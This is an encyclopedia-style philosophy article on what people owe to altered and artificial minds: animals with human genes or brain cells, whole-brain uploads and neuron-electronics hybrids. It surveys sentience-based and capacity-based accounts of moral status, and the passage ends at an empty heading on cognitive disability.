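# Moral obligations to enhanced animals, uploaded minds and biological-digital hybrids

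## The beings in question and what it means for them to have moral status

The ethics of altered and artificial minds concerns what people owe to beings whose minds technology has changed or made. Such beings include animals with human genes or neurons in their brains, brains copied into software, and living neurons joined to electronics. Most of the duties at stake are already generally accepted, such as not hurting an animal without good reason, not killing another person, asking before experimenting on someone, and giving the animals in one's care a life that suits them. It is less clear which of these duties apply to a being that neither "animal" nor "human" describes well.

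According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human/Non-Human Chimeras* (2009), bioethicists began seriously discussing mixtures of human and animal after researchers in Wisconsin isolated the first human embryonic stem cell lines in 1998. Work on copying brains into software usually starts from a technical roadmap that Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom published in 2008. Both discussions borrow their main concepts from an older debate about animals, infants and people with severe cognitive disabilities.

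### Three kinds of beings

The simplest example of an altered animal is a monkey with a human brain gene. Shi, Luo and colleagues (2019), in *Transgenic rhesus monkeys carrying the human MCPH1 gene copies show human-like neoteny*, described macaques that carry the human version of a gene important for brain growth, and whose brains develop on a slower, more human-like schedule. Meng, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Brain developmental and cortical connectivity changes in transgenic monkeys*, did the same with a different human gene. Neural chimeras, animals whose brains contain living cells from another species, also exist. As of December 2026, there are no uplifted animals, meaning animals whose mental capacities far exceed those of their species.

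An upload would be a whole brain emulation of one particular animal or person, meaning software that reproduces the workings of that individual's brain from a detailed scan. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, distinguish this from a simulation, which matches a brain's outputs without reproducing the processes inside it. A chatbot trained on someone's diary might imitate the diarist well, but it would still be a simulation. If someone asked it about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it would probably make one up.

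No one has uploaded a human or any other mammal. By 2025, the largest piece of human brain mapped down to its synapses was about a cubic millimetre, and researchers had fully checked only 104 of its neurons. A Stanford project to build a "digital twin" of the human brain is still a plan, with data collection due to take five years, according to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026). Work on the fruit fly is much further along. Eon Systems has run a model of a fly's brain inside a simulated body (*How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly*, 2026), though Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, flatly denies that anyone has uploaded a fly.

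Biological-digital hybrids combine living neural tissue and electronics so that they work as one. A simple example is a layer of human neurons on a chip, with electrodes that stimulate the cells and record how they respond. Such cultures already exist, but as far as anyone knows, none has a mental life like an animal's. Hybrids also include animals and people whose brains work together with an implant, and computer-connected brain organoids, which are small three-dimensional pieces of brain-like tissue grown from stem cells.

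### Moral status, sentience and persons

A being has moral status if it matters morally for its own sake, so that others can wrong it. DeGrazia and Millum (2021), in *Moral Status*, give the example of someone who beats a bird to death. This wrongs the bird, even if nobody owns it and nobody ever finds out. Smashing a painting may also be wrong, but the victim is the painting's owner. On their analysis, a being has moral status when it has interests and moral agents have obligations, based on those interests, about how to treat it. A being has an interest in something if getting it or not can affect how well the being's life goes.

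The wrongness of an act is poor evidence of the moral status of the being it affects. A technician who pours bleach into a colleague's neuron culture wrongs the colleague, and perhaps the donor whose cells they were. Whether the technician also wrongs the culture is a separate question, and the only one that bears on the culture's moral status. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status* makes the same point using the example of parents, who have an extra reason not to kill their own child. That reason comes from the relationship and does not give the child a higher moral status than other children.

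Philosophers also disagree about what it means to have moral status. For a utilitarian, who judges acts by the total good they produce, it means that the being's pleasures, pains and other interests count toward that total. Most other philosophers think it also means that we have duties to the being itself, which can hold even when breaking them would produce a better total.

Full moral status is the status that people ordinarily give to adult humans. It centres on a very strong presumption against killing the being, experimenting on it or making it suffer for the benefit of others. Some philosophers add strong reasons to aid it and to treat it fairly. The presumption may give way in extreme cases, perhaps when a great many lives are at stake, but overriding it is still regrettable. Some considerations carry no weight against it at all, such as the pleasure that someone might take in killing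 a person. Beings with full moral status also have equal status. For example, killing a person of eighty is usually thought to be as wrong as killing one of twenty, although the younger victim loses far more.

Sentience is the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad to the one who has them, such as pain, nausea, delight, anxiety or a cheerful mood. The term describes what a being is like and leaves open how anyone should treat it. DeGrazia and Millum count a creature as sentient if it can have even one such feeling. They judge the evidence of sentience overwhelming for mammals and birds, fairly strong for bony fish and octopuses, and mixed for insects.

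A person is a being with higher capacities such as self-awareness, planning and moral reasoning, whether or not it is human. The idea goes back to John Locke, who described a person as a thinking being that can consider itself as the same being at different times and places. DeGrazia and Millum define this more precisely as having a narrative identity, meaning some understanding of oneself as the subject of a life story. By this measure a newborn baby is not yet a person, while an upload or an uplifted ape could be one. Some writers use "person" to mean any being with full moral status. That usage causes trouble here because philosophers still dispute which beings have that status, and calling a being a person would assume the answer.

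Philosophers also disagree about whether moral status requires sentience. DeGrazia and Millum hold that all sentient beings have moral status and that, with small qualifications about past and future sentience, no others do. In *Once More, Without Feeling* (2025), Mogensen argues that autonomy could also confer moral status, even on a being for which nothing can go well or badly.

### Three questions about one mouse

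Arguments about altered beings often conflate three questions: whether the being counts morally at all, how strongly its interests or claims count compared with those of others, and what is good or bad for it.

An ordinary case shows why it helps to keep the last two apart. Most people would say that confining a healthy man to one house for life is worse than doing the same to a healthy cat. One explanation is that humans matter more than cats. DeGrazia and Millum prefer the explanation that the man loses more, because his plans, work and friendships depend on the world outside. They apply the same reasoning to death. On their view, a cat's pain matters exactly as much as an equal pain in a human, and differences in how we should treat cats and humans come from what each has to lose.

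Altered mice illustrate all three. Lavazza's *When sentience becomes a moving target* (2026) describes how Kaganovsky and colleagues engineered mice in 2026 so that much of the cerebral cortex and hippocampus never formed, then transplanted human neural organoids into the empty space. The human cells multiplied and largely filled the gap. According to WYSO's *Mice with human brain cells offer a tool to study disease* (2026), the mice whose brains had filled out did better on memory tasks and in interactions with other mice.

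If sentience is enough for moral status, an ordinary mouse already has it, and adding human cells does not change its status. This mouse is a harder case because it had no cortex before the transplant. Many scientists tie consciousness to the cortex, but the neuroscientist Bjorn Merker has argued that a basic form of consciousness can exist without one. If Merker is right, the mouse probably had moral status all along. If he is wrong, the transplant may have given it moral status for the first time.

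The transplant could change what is good or bad for the mouse without changing its moral status. If it let the mouse remember its cagemates for months, which the experiment did not measure, housing the mouse alone would take more from it than from an ordinary mouse.

How strongly the mouse's interests count is a separate question. If all sentient beings deserve equal consideration, a given amount of distress matters equally before and after the operation. If higher capacities raise moral status, the mouse's status rises only if it gained the right sort of capacity, and a better memory for cagemates falls far short of self-awareness.

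Some philosophers who rank beings by status would weigh a harm by multiplying its size, *h*, by a number for the victim's status, *w*. In an invented example, solitary housing might reduce an ordinary mouse's wellbeing by 2 units and the altered mouse's by 6. With equal consideration, *w* is 1 for everyone, so the harms weigh 2 and 6. On a ranked view that gives every mouse a *w* of 0.1, they weigh 0.2 and 0.6. Isolation is three times as bad for the altered mouse on both views, although its status has not changed on either. If the transplant also doubled its *w* to 0.2, its harm would weigh 1.2, six times that of the ordinary mouse. Someone who knew only that isolating the altered mouse was worse could not tell whether *h* or *w* had changed. If a being does not count at all, its *w* is zero, and the size of *h* makes no difference.

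The formula suits views on which we add up and compare interests. It fits rights badly, because a right not to be killed is supposed to rule out that comparison. Timmer (2023), in *On the Idea of Degrees of Moral Status*, allows for this by separating two ways in which status can vary. One is the weight of the reasons to protect a being's rights and interests. The other is which rights and interests are protected at all. For example, a mouse might have a claim against being hurt but none against being killed painlessly. Timmer also points out that a being with many protected interests may still have lower status than a being with few, so the altered mouse could gain many new social needs without rising in status.

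### Thresholds and scales

Anyone who thinks that moral status comes in degrees has to explain how it rises with whatever grounds it. On a threshold account, all beings above a certain level have equal status. For example, if full moral status is grounded in the capacity to value things (to think of them as good and worth defending), then a being that can value only one thing, and only occasionally, has the same status as a philosopher. On a scalar account, status keeps rising with the capacity, so the philosopher has higher status.

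Tom Regan gave equal status to every "subject-of-a-life", his term for a creature with a conscious life of its own that can go well or badly. Shelly Kagan argues that status comes in degrees, so an elephant's interests count for more than a lizard's comparable interests. Many people probably combine the two views, treating all persons as equals and ranking other beings on a scale below them.

If moral status rises with intelligence on a pure scale, then more intelligent people have a stronger right not to be killed than less intelligent people, and almost nobody will accept that. Threshold accounts avoid this result, but their defenders must explain why differences in capacity matter so much below the line, such as between a mouse and a dolphin, and then stop mattering above it. They must also explain why the line is where it is.

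In *Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status*, Floris and Timmer (2025) discuss where to put the line for moral status. The usual defence of such a line is that it is only vague, like the line between bald and not bald. Floris and Timmer reply that vagueness and arbitrariness are different defects. A line is vague when some cases in the middle have no definite answer, and one can handle those by being cautious. It is arbitrary when nobody can give a good reason for putting it at one level of capacity rather than the level just below, and caution doesn't supply that reason. They conclude that status can rise only moderately at any line, and that large differences must come from how far beings stand from it. If so, they argue, nobody can consistently hold both that all persons are equal and that persons rank far above other animals. That is a lot to give up, and a defender of human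 equality might well prefer to accept an arbitrary line, but the usual appeal to vagueness does not seem to answer the objection.

### Why altered beings put these accounts under strain

For ordinary creatures, the choice of theory often makes little practical difference because species, origin, body and mental capacity go together, but technology can separate these features.

| Being | Species | Origin | Body | Mental capacities |
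|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adult human | Human | Born to human parents | Human | A person's |
| Macaque with a human brain gene | Macaque, plus a human gene | Born after gene transfer | Macaque | Close to a macaque's |
| Mouse with human cortical tissue | Mouse, plus human cells | Bred, then given a transplant | Mouse | Uncertain, probably near a mouse's |
| Upload of a person (hypothetical) | None in the biological sense | Copied from a scan | None, or a simulated one | A person's, if the copy works |
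| Human neurons on a chip | Human cells, but no organism | Grown in a laboratory | None | None known |

Of the beings in the last two rows, the neurons on the chip have the stronger claim if human biology is what matters, since an upload has no cells, but the upload has the stronger claim if mental capacities matter. No ordinary human or animal forces such a stark choice between the two criteria. Infants and people with severe cognitive disabilities come closest, and most people refuse to let capacity decide their moral status. But they are also human beings with human families, so we can't tell from this refusal which of those two facts matters to people.

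People make most of these beings for a purpose, usually research, which raises the question of whether their origin affects how they may be treated. *A framework for the ethical assessment of chimeric animal research* sets out a "principle of commensurability", under which nobody should treat a chimera in a way that does not fit its moral status, however it came into existence and whatever its species. This principle rules out the argument that a creature may be used in experiments because it was made for them, but it does not specify what moral status the creature has.

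Altered beings can also fill the gaps in mental capacity between existing species. Among living species, only the apes fall between macaques and humans, and the gap between apes and humans is still wide, so people have seldom needed to decide exactly where in that range a moral threshold lies. A laboratory could in principle produce a graded series of animals by adding human genes one at a time or human tissue in small amounts. If the animals' capacities also rose in small steps, an ethics committee that approved an experiment on one animal and refused it on the next would have to explain the difference between them.

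## The view that the capacity to feel is what counts

The simplest account of moral status bases it on sentience, the capacity to feel. Jeremy Bentham suggested this in 1789, when he wrote that the question to ask about animals is whether they can suffer, and Peter Singer built *Animal Liberation* (1975) on the same idea. If they are right, altering an animal's brain may change what the animal needs, but it affects whether the animal has moral status only if it adds or removes the capacity to feel.

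### From feeling to equal weight

On this view, sentience matters because it gives a being interests. A car needs oil, but it has no point of view from which going without would be worse. DeGrazia (2022), in *Robots with Moral Status?*, thinks the same is true of plants, which have biological needs but cannot care whether they are met. A creature that can feel cares whether its needs are met, so it has interests, and DeGrazia thinks that giving those interests no weight would be a kind of bigotry.

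So far this shows only that sentient beings count for something. To see why their interests might count equally, suppose that a man and a monkey have toothaches of the same intensity and length. The man's ability to do algebra does not make his tooth hurt more. If some other ability did, the two pains would no longer be equally intense. *Future challenges for UK regulation of brain organoid research* quotes Singer's summary that "pain is pain". It also cites Jeff McMahan, who thinks killing a cow is less wrong than killing a person, but finds it less intuitive that a cow's physical suffering matters less than equivalent suffering in a person.

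Most people nonetheless believe that humans matter more. In *Moral Status*, DeGrazia and Millum give several reasons to distrust this belief. Humans gain from it, people tend to be biased against those who seem different from them, and animals cannot argue back. These reasons show that the belief could easily be mistaken, but not that it is.

Giving similar interests equal weight does not rule out harming one being to help another. On DeGrazia and Millum's model, causing one animal moderate pain to prevent greater harm to another is permissible unless the first animal has a right that forbids it.

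### Chimeras and "human" capacities

Most debate about animals with human brain cells has been about whether they might begin to think like humans. Koplin (2019) argues in *Human-Animal Chimeras* that this is the wrong test. Some uniquely human capacities, perhaps including the ability to read sheet music, have no moral importance, while other animals share some of the important ones, such as the capacity to suffer. Koplin adds that finding a capacity in other animals doesn't show that it is unimportant. This last point seems the hardest to answer, because if uniqueness mattered, a chimeric monkey's ability to plan would lose its importance once someone discovered planning in crows.

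A defender of the usual test could reply that "human" is only shorthand. On this view, people worry about human neurons because human brains produce the capacities that give humans their status, and they should worry just as much about any other brain that produced those capacities. Koplin's argument shows that the importance of the relevant capacities must be defended on its own merits. It does not refute the reply, since someone who believes self-awareness matters can try to give that defense.

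Koplin takes up the philosopher Joshua Shepherd's proposal that moral status depends on the value of a being's conscious experiences. DeGrazia (2019), in *Human‐Animal Chimeras, “Human” Cognitive Capacities, and Moral Status*, welcomes this as an improvement on human-centred habits of thought. On Shepherd's proposal, a being capable of loving affection might have higher status than one with only basic feelings, and so take priority when their interests conflict. That goes beyond equal consideration, because even a pinprick might matter more in the being with higher status.

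### Animals, uploads and hybrids

Altered mammals are the easiest case for the sentience view, because ordinary members of their species already count. Whether uploads count depends on whether software can feel. DeGrazia keeps an open mind about which materials can support consciousness, and holds that a sentient machine would have moral status even though it was not alive. He argues that a corpse lacks moral status because it has no mental life. He also says a being could have emotions without bodily sensations, and imagines a robot that is annoyed at getting a child to school late. Similarly, an upload without a simulated body might be lonely even if it never felt physical pain, and its keepers would then have reason not to leave it alone.

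DeGrazia thinks that hybrid robots containing neural tissue are better candidates for consciousness than purely electronic ones, because neural tissue is known to support consciousness. But having neural tissue doesn't show that a robot is conscious, since people in dreamless sleep have it too and are not conscious. Koplin and Savulescu (2020), in *Moral Limits of Brain Organoid Research*, consider it plausible that brain organoids could one day become conscious. If a human organoid could feel pain, its pain would matter exactly as much as an equal pain in a mouse. How to treat an organoid when nobody can tell whether it feels anything is a separate problem.

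### Two macaques housed alone

Suppose researchers keep two macaques in separate cages for three months during an infection study. One is ordinary. The other has an enhancement, far beyond anything that exists today, that lets it remember particular events, learn the laboratory's weekly routine and think about what will happen to it next week.

The two animals share most of their interests, including food, warmth and freedom from pain. If they have equally painful wounds and the laboratory has one dose of painkiller left, the enhanced macaque has no better claim to it than the other.

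Both also need company. *Depressive-like behavioral response of adult male rhesus monkeys during routine animal husbandry* (Hennessy, McCowan and colleagues, 2014) reports that 18 of 26 adult males showed a hunched, depressed-looking posture in their first week after moving from outdoor groups to individual indoor cages. *Recognising depression in non-human primates* describes an experiment that moved 12 macaques indoors alone and 12 with a companion, for eight days at a time. The two groups hunched about equally during the first stay. During a second stay, after two weeks back in their original group, the solitary animals hunched more and were less active. None met the criteria for depression, but the stays were short, and longer isolation may be worse. *Effects of Social Housing Changes on Immunity and Vaccine-Specific Immune Responses* reports that a lack of contact with other macaques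 is associated with self-injury and repetitive behaviour.

The imagined macaque's enhanced abilities would give it additional interests. An ordinary macaque can probably get bored, but the enhanced one would master a puzzle sooner and need new ones more often. It could also dread events days ahead. If both animals receive an injection every Thursday, the ordinary macaque might become distressed when the technician arrives, while the enhanced one might start worrying on Monday. Those extra days of fear would harm it, even if the needle hurt both animals equally. Foresight might also help, because the macaque might bear isolation better if it understood that the isolation would end.

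The enhanced macaque's need for company is harder to meet. An ordinary macaque could groom it and keep it warm, but might not be able to follow its games or signals. The enhanced macaque might therefore need a companion that is also enhanced.

The ordinary macaque should therefore have a companion unless the study cannot work with one and its expected benefits are large enough to justify the harm. The enhanced macaque has the same claim, and also a claim to more varied activities, a companion of similar ability, and a routine that limits its dread. If the laboratory could provide company for only one, it should choose the one that isolation would harm more. That would probably be the enhanced macaque, unless understanding its situation made isolation much easier to bear.

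A laboratory that makes only one enhanced macaque cannot give it a companion of its own kind, so it should consider this before making the animal. *The Ever Conscious View and the Contingency of Moral Status* (Harman 2020) gives an example of how a being that does not exist can affect what someone should do now. Alice has promised to have lunch with a friend, but learns that unless she sees a doctor at lunchtime, she will create a child who will suffer for a few months and then die. She rightly breaks her promise, and the child never exists. Harman concludes that we should ask whether an act would harm anyone, and then whether those it harmed would have moral status if we did it. By that test, predictable loneliness is a reason against making a single enhanced macaque, though a weaker one than Alice's if the animal's life would still be good overall.

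### What laboratories already owe ordinary animals

An ordinary macaque needs most of what the enhanced macaque needs, and some critics think the debate about humanised animals has obscured this. Fenton (2017), in *The lure of human-animal chimera research*, argues that researchers should look at the capacities animals already have instead of asking whether a chimera is too human to exploit. The animals Fenton describes can suffer trauma, form deep bonds and help one another.

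Figures on research primates support the complaint. *Temperament Predicts the Quality of Social Interactions in Captive Female Rhesus Macaques* reports that about 70,000 primates were used in US research in 2019, and cites a 2014 survey in which roughly 83% of research rhesus macaques had social housing. About one in six did not, and isolation harms macaques even when they carry no human genes.

In *What's Wrong with Human/Nonhuman Chimera Research?*, Insoo Hyun asks which new psychological trait could raise a research animal's moral status enough to make using it in science unacceptable. Hyun thinks only human-like self-consciousness might qualify. Hyun assumes that using the animal is acceptable at its present status, which defenders of the sentience view dispute.

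In *Response to the ISSCR guidelines on human–animal chimera research*, Koplin (2022) makes a related criticism of the "Three Rs", the widely used principles of replacing animals, reducing their numbers and refining procedures to limit suffering. Under these principles, researchers should avoid unnecessary suffering but need not weigh the necessary suffering against the value of the experiment. Koplin concludes that the Three Rs treat research animals as if their moral status were negligible.

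Equal consideration does not forbid all animal research. It might allow three months of isolation for a vaccine that would save many lives, but it would not allow the same isolation just because single cages are easier to clean.

### Conscious minds without feeling

A conscious being might see, think and pursue goals such as advancing science without ever feeling pleasure, pain, joy or distress. Chalmers, in *Sentience and Moral Status*, calls such beings "Vulcans", after the unemotional people in *Star Trek*. An upload might become a Vulcan if its makers edited out its emotions, perhaps to spare it loneliness. If only beings that can feel good or bad count morally, its makers could then delete it for convenience without wronging it.

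Chalmers thinks this is clearly mistaken. He says it would be monstrous to kill a Vulcan to save an hour's travel, and that nobody should kill five Vulcans to save one ordinary human. For readers who do not share these reactions, he adds an argument about people whose pleasures and pains are extremely faint. If these people matter as much as anyone else, it is hard to see why the tiny step from faint feelings to none should make a huge moral difference. If they matter much less, then actual people with a narrow emotional range also matter less than others, which Chalmers finds monstrous too.

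DeGrazia responds to a similar case, of angel-like beings that have values but no feelings. He argues that if they care about their aims, they will tend to feel frustrated when they fail, so they are sentient after all. If they are indifferent, nothing can hurt them, so they don't need moral protection.

Chalmers denies that having goals requires feelings. People do many mundane things that bring them no pleasure, and neuroscientists distinguish between brain systems for wanting and for liking, and they think each can work without the other. The philosopher Declan Smithies objects that motivation without feeling gives no reason to act. He uses Warren Quinn's example of a man who is disposed to turn on radios without wanting to hear anything. Chalmers replies that Vulcans are different because they judge their goals to be important and act on that judgement.

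The argument from faint feelings seems to be a problem for DeGrazia's view in particular. He and Millum think that wellbeing includes the satisfaction of desires that matter to one's life story, as well as enjoyment. Someone with faint feelings and a great ambition could therefore lose a lot by failing, and very little of that loss would be how the failure felt. It would be strange if removing the last trace of feeling reduced that loss to nothing. DeGrazia offers unpersuaded readers an amendment under which a being has moral status if it is conscious and either is sentient or has values. This would include the edited upload and change little else in his view.

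This view would not protect every conscious being. Smithies imagines a blob on the ocean floor that occasionally experiences brightness and nothing else, and concludes that it has no moral status. Chalmers leans towards giving it partial status but is unsure. Luke Roelofs takes a middle position: only conscious states that motivate a being confer status, so Vulcans count and the blob does not. Brain organoids could make this a practical question. *Human Brain Organoid Research and Applications* suggests that if they ever become conscious, their first experiences are likely to be neither good nor bad.

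The blog post *Vulcan Interests and Moral Status* (2020) distinguishes whether anything in a Vulcan's life is good or bad for it from whether the Vulcan matters morally. Even if nothing in its life is good or bad for it, that lack might be bad for it compared with the life it could have. We would then have strong moral reasons to give it feelings. For the edited upload, this would mean restoring the emotions its makers removed.

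### Minds that are not conscious now

A macaque under anaesthetic feels nothing, but it keeps the capacity to feel and so remains sentient. A chimeric fetus that has not yet developed that capacity is a harder case. On Harman's Ever Conscious View, a living being has moral status throughout its life if it is conscious at any point in it. An early fetus that will grow up therefore already has moral status, even if another in exactly the same condition never has it because it will die before becoming conscious. Harman argues that this explains why a pregnant woman can owe care to an early fetus even though early abortion needs no moral justification.

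Critics object that this would make abortion justify itself, since killing the fetus ensures that it never had moral status. Harman replies with the test from Alice's case. If someone aborted the fetus, it would have no moral status, so harm to the fetus is not a reason against the abortion, whether or not the abortion happens. By the same reasoning, destroying a chimeric embryo early does not wrong it, but damaging its brain and then bringing it to term harms an animal with moral status.

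Harman's view covers only living beings, so it would apply to uploads only if it were extended to software. A stored brain emulation that never ran would then have no moral status, but running it for one conscious second would give it status for as long as it existed. Harman accepts the equivalent result for a fetus that is conscious for a single moment. Lovering, in *The Ever Conscious View*, judges the theory implausible as it stands. Even if a paused upload had moral status, deleting it would not necessarily be wrong. Harman notes that ending the life of a permanently unconscious patient often does the patient no harm. But if the upload could be restarted, deletion might deprive it of a good future.

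### Killing

Singer denies that counting like interests equally makes killing a macaque as bad as killing a person, even though both lose their lives, partly because humans have different capacities and leave behind people who love them. Harman (2003), in *The Potentiality Problem*, like DeGrazia and Millum, explains the difference by what each victim loses, which for a person includes future plans and the chance to say goodbye. In Harman's example, which uses made-up numbers, death is a harm of 10 for a baby, which loses an adult human life, and 5 for a cat. Both harms count in full, so the reason against killing the baby is twice as strong.

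An enhanced macaque would similarly lose more by dying if it had plans and hopes for the future. It might have more to lose even before its new abilities appeared. Harman imagines kittens given a serum that will make them as mentally sophisticated as adult humans. She argues that once the serum has interacted sufficiently with a kitten's own cells, harming the kitten is as serious as harming a human baby. A kitten that has not had the serum does not have the potential for this sophistication, even though someone could inject the kitten with it.

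The sentience view can therefore explain why killing an enhanced animal is worse, but that does not give the animal the strong protection that people ordinarily have. Suppose that an enhanced macaque would lose 10 units of wellbeing by dying and an ordinary one would lose 4. If killing the enhanced macaque were the only way to save three ordinary ones, adding up the losses would favour killing it, by 12 to 10. The same reasoning could favour killing a person to save enough animals, or sacrificing people for a being that could gain far more wellbeing than humans can.

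DeGrazia and Millum avoid this result by giving persons rights that block such trade-offs. They give weaker rights to animals that have some awareness of themselves over time but do not understand their lives as a full story. On their view, an enhanced macaque that came to understand its life this way would gain stronger protection against being sacrificed for others, but its pain would still count the same as an ordinary macaque's.

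## The view that higher mental capacities raise a being's status

DeGrazia and Millum start from sentience and then add rights for persons. Many other philosophers treat the capacities of persons as central. They hold that a being that is aware of itself, governs its own choices and can be held responsible for them has claims that a merely sentient being lacks. On this view, an animal that gained these capacities would also gain the claims.

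An altered animal may need different treatment without rising in status, as with the mouse that received human tissue. The National Humanities Center's *Enhancing Moral Status?* (2011) gives the example of chimpanzees whose status would rise because technology had made them as autonomous and rational as adult humans. They would gain "human" rights if those rights rest on autonomy.

### Why these capacities might matter

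Philosophers in the tradition of Immanuel Kant base respect on the ability to govern oneself by reasons. A being with this ability chooses its own ends, and others must not use it merely as a means to theirs. A vet who sedates a struggling dog for a scan it needs does the dog no wrong. But a doctor who sedates a competent patient for the same scan after the patient has refused it wrongs the patient, even if the scan saves the patient's life. The difference is hard to explain by comparing benefits and harms, since both scans do more good than harm.

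Contractualists, who think of morality as principles that people can justify to one another, reach a similar conclusion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cognitive Disability and Moral Status*, they base full moral status on the capacity for relationships of mutual recognition, so someone abandoned on a desert island still has full status. Other philosophers argue that beings able to value their own future have a stronger interest in staying alive. But the combined interests of enough animals could still outweigh that interest, as in the case of the three macaques.

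Jeff McMahan's two-tier account, in *The Ethics of Killing* (2002), avoids that result. In the lower tier, the wrongness of killing depends on the victim's interest in continuing to live. McMahan (2009) explains in *Cognitive Disability and Cognitive Enhancement* that this interest depends on how good the victim's future would be, discounted if the victim would have only weak psychological links to its later self. A fetus has very weak links, so McMahan thinks death is not a great misfortune for it. Beings in the upper tier command respect, and killing one is worse than its losses alone would make it. If an enhanced macaque reached that tier, nobody could justify killing it just by showing that three ordinary macaques would lose slightly more between them.

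Shelly Kagan's *How to Count Animals* (2019) replaces the two tiers with a hierarchy. Kagan thinks an equally severe harm matters more in a human than in a dog or a cow, so even a toothache would matter more in a human than an equally painful one in a monkey. *Moral Status, Luck, and Modal Capacities* (2021) argues that intuition supports this view less than it first seems to. Kagan also grants some rights to any being with any autonomy, meaning that it can form preferences, choose among them and set its own goals. He thinks these rights grow stronger as autonomy increases. On this view, an enhanced macaque would rise in status gradually.

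The hierarchy is based on mental capacities rather than species. The Oxford Uehiro Centre's *The Moral Significance of Animal Suffering* reports an example from one of Kagan's lectures: nobody thinks Superman matters less because he isn't human. Kagan concludes that most people favour persons rather than humans as such. He also thinks that most of the harm people do to animals is unjustified, even given the hierarchy.

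### Streiffer's argument from reasonable assurances

If an animal could gain the moral status of an adult human, a laboratory might give it that status and still treat it as a laboratory animal. Robert Streiffer based an argument on this danger in 2005, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains the argument in its entry on chimeras.

Suppose that human stem cells raise a monkey's status to that of a normal adult human. Whether this is objectionable from the monkey's point of view depends on how its life goes afterwards. High status would not make up for constant pain, but a monkey that received everything its new status entitled it to would have no grounds for complaint.

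The monkey's treatment should match its new entitlements, and an improvement on an ordinary laboratory monkey's life is not enough. The researchers might say that the monkey is better off than it would have been without the cells, but that does not justify giving it less than it is entitled to. Similarly, an employer who pays less than justice requires cannot defend the wage by saying that the worker would be even poorer without the job.

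In practice, the monkey's treatment would probably fall far short of what its new status requires. Committees that oversee animal research allow scientists to sacrifice an animal's most basic interests for almost any valid scientific purpose, whereas committees that oversee human research forbid harmful experiments without informed consent. A monkey with human cells would come under the animal committee, and the experiments it approved would be morally equivalent to confining, hurting or killing an adult human. Streiffer concludes that it is impermissible to raise an animal's status to this level without reasonable assurances that people will respect the new status.

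Researchers would struggle to give such assurances. They mostly use animals for procedures that would be unethical on people, so respecting the monkey would usually mean abandoning the experiment. They would also have to offer it a decent life, and it is hard to imagine what such a life would be like. If the procedure were mild enough to be ethical on people, human volunteers would usually provide better information about humans, and using the monkey instead would look like exploitation.

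This argument is not an objection to enhancement itself. Nor does it imply that admitting monkeys to human status would diminish that status, which people already extend to newcomers whenever they have children. But it does depend on the assumption that ordinary monkeys rank well below humans. Anyone who rejects that assumption will think that most harmful experiments on monkeys were wrong even without the human cells. The argument is also hard to apply, because it is uncertain what human cells can do to an animal's mind and philosophers disagree about how much mental capacity is enough.

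### Arnason's enhanced monkeys

Arnason, in *The Moral Status of Cognitively Enhanced Monkeys and Other Novel Beings* (2021), tries to identify which capacities would be enough. He complains that many writers appeal vaguely to rationality or consciousness without explaining how they produce moral status. He proposes that a specific capacity gives a being a specific interest, which in turn gives it a right.

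| Capacity | Interest | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness of oneself in the past, present and future | Continuing to live | Life |
| Awareness of one's position and life story, with plans for the future | Not being confined or coerced | Freedom |
| Awareness of one's body, and valuing its integrity | Keeping one's body intact | Physical integrity |
| Reflecting on one's reasons for acting | Making one's own decisions | Respect for autonomy |
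| Feeling pleasure and pain | Not suffering | Not being wrongfully harmed |

Arnason counts a being as a person, with full moral status, if it is self-conscious and can think about its own thoughts. A being with both abilities has the first four capacities. A lesser enhancement, such as the better short-term memory that Shi and colleagues found in their macaques, would not change a monkey's status, although Arnason accepts that altered monkeys might suffer more, for instance as outcasts among other monkeys. If a monkey became self-conscious, scientists could ethically use it only in experiments that they could also perform on humans. Arnason therefore calls it self-defeating to create such a monkey for research.

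He and Streiffer agree about that monkey, but Arnason's account is very permissive about all the others. He thinks a sentient monkey without self-consciousness has no interest in continued life, so on his account killing it painlessly would not violate its rights. Harman's view that even a cat loses something when it dies seems more plausible.

The single threshold is also hard to reconcile with the table. A monkey might be aware of itself over time but unable to examine its reasons for acting. By Arnason's reasoning, it would have a right to life but no right to autonomy, which looks like a status between an animal's and a person's. He could reply that the capacities always occur together, but that is a claim about monkey brains, and he gives no evidence for it.

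### Animals that could be enhanced but have not been

If becoming a person raises an animal's status, perhaps the mere possibility of becoming one does too. Tooley, in *Abortion and Infanticide* (1972), uses a kitten to argue that it does not. He imagines a chemical that, once injected into a kitten's brain, makes it grow into a cat that can think and use language as adult humans do. He then argues in three steps:

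1. The adult cat would have the same right to life as an adult human, because no morally significant difference would remain between them.
2. It would not be seriously wrong to withhold the injection from a newborn kitten and kill it instead. The invention of the chemical does not give every kitten a right to life.
3. If someone injects a kitten by accident, it is not seriously wrong to stop the process before the new capacities appear, either with an antidote or by killing the kitten.

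Tooley needs his moral symmetry principle to get from the second step to the third. If a process has only one morally important result, stopping it is no worse than choosing not to start it, provided the motives are the same and stopping it takes little effort. He supports the principle with the case of Jones, who wants Smith dead. Jones is just as bad if he gleefully fails to warn Smith about a bomb as if he shoots him.

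Tooley mainly argues against the belief that a human fetus has a right to life because of what it will become. He thinks a being has a serious right to life only if it has a concept of itself as a continuing subject of experiences and believes that it is one. He accepts that newborn babies fail this test, so he considers infanticide shortly after birth morally permissible. He also worries that some adult animals may pass it.

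Critics can object to the third step because Smith has a right to life whichever way Jones kills him, whereas it is disputed whether the injected kitten has gained one. Harman draws the opposite conclusion to Tooley's from a similar case, in which kittens are given a serum. But Tooley and Harman agree that having the chemical available does not change what a laboratory owes to kittens that nobody has injected.

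McMahan makes a related point about misfortune with "Superchimp", a chimpanzee that receives gene therapy soon after birth and grows up with mental abilities like those of a human child. If an injury reduced Superchimp to the level of an ordinary chimpanzee, it would have suffered a terrible loss, even though its mind would be normal for its species. An ordinary chimpanzee has lost nothing, and its life is not a deprivation just because scientists could have enhanced it.

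The fact that a baby will develop by itself, while a chimpanzee needs outside help, might explain these cases, but it may not support a sharp moral line. McMahan, in *On 'Modal Personism'*, describes this as a distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic potential, and thinks the difference is only one of degree. He considers a dog that could slowly become a person after someone inserted a gene sequence. The dog's potential is extrinsic because it depends on a substantial addition from outside.

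### People with severe cognitive disabilities

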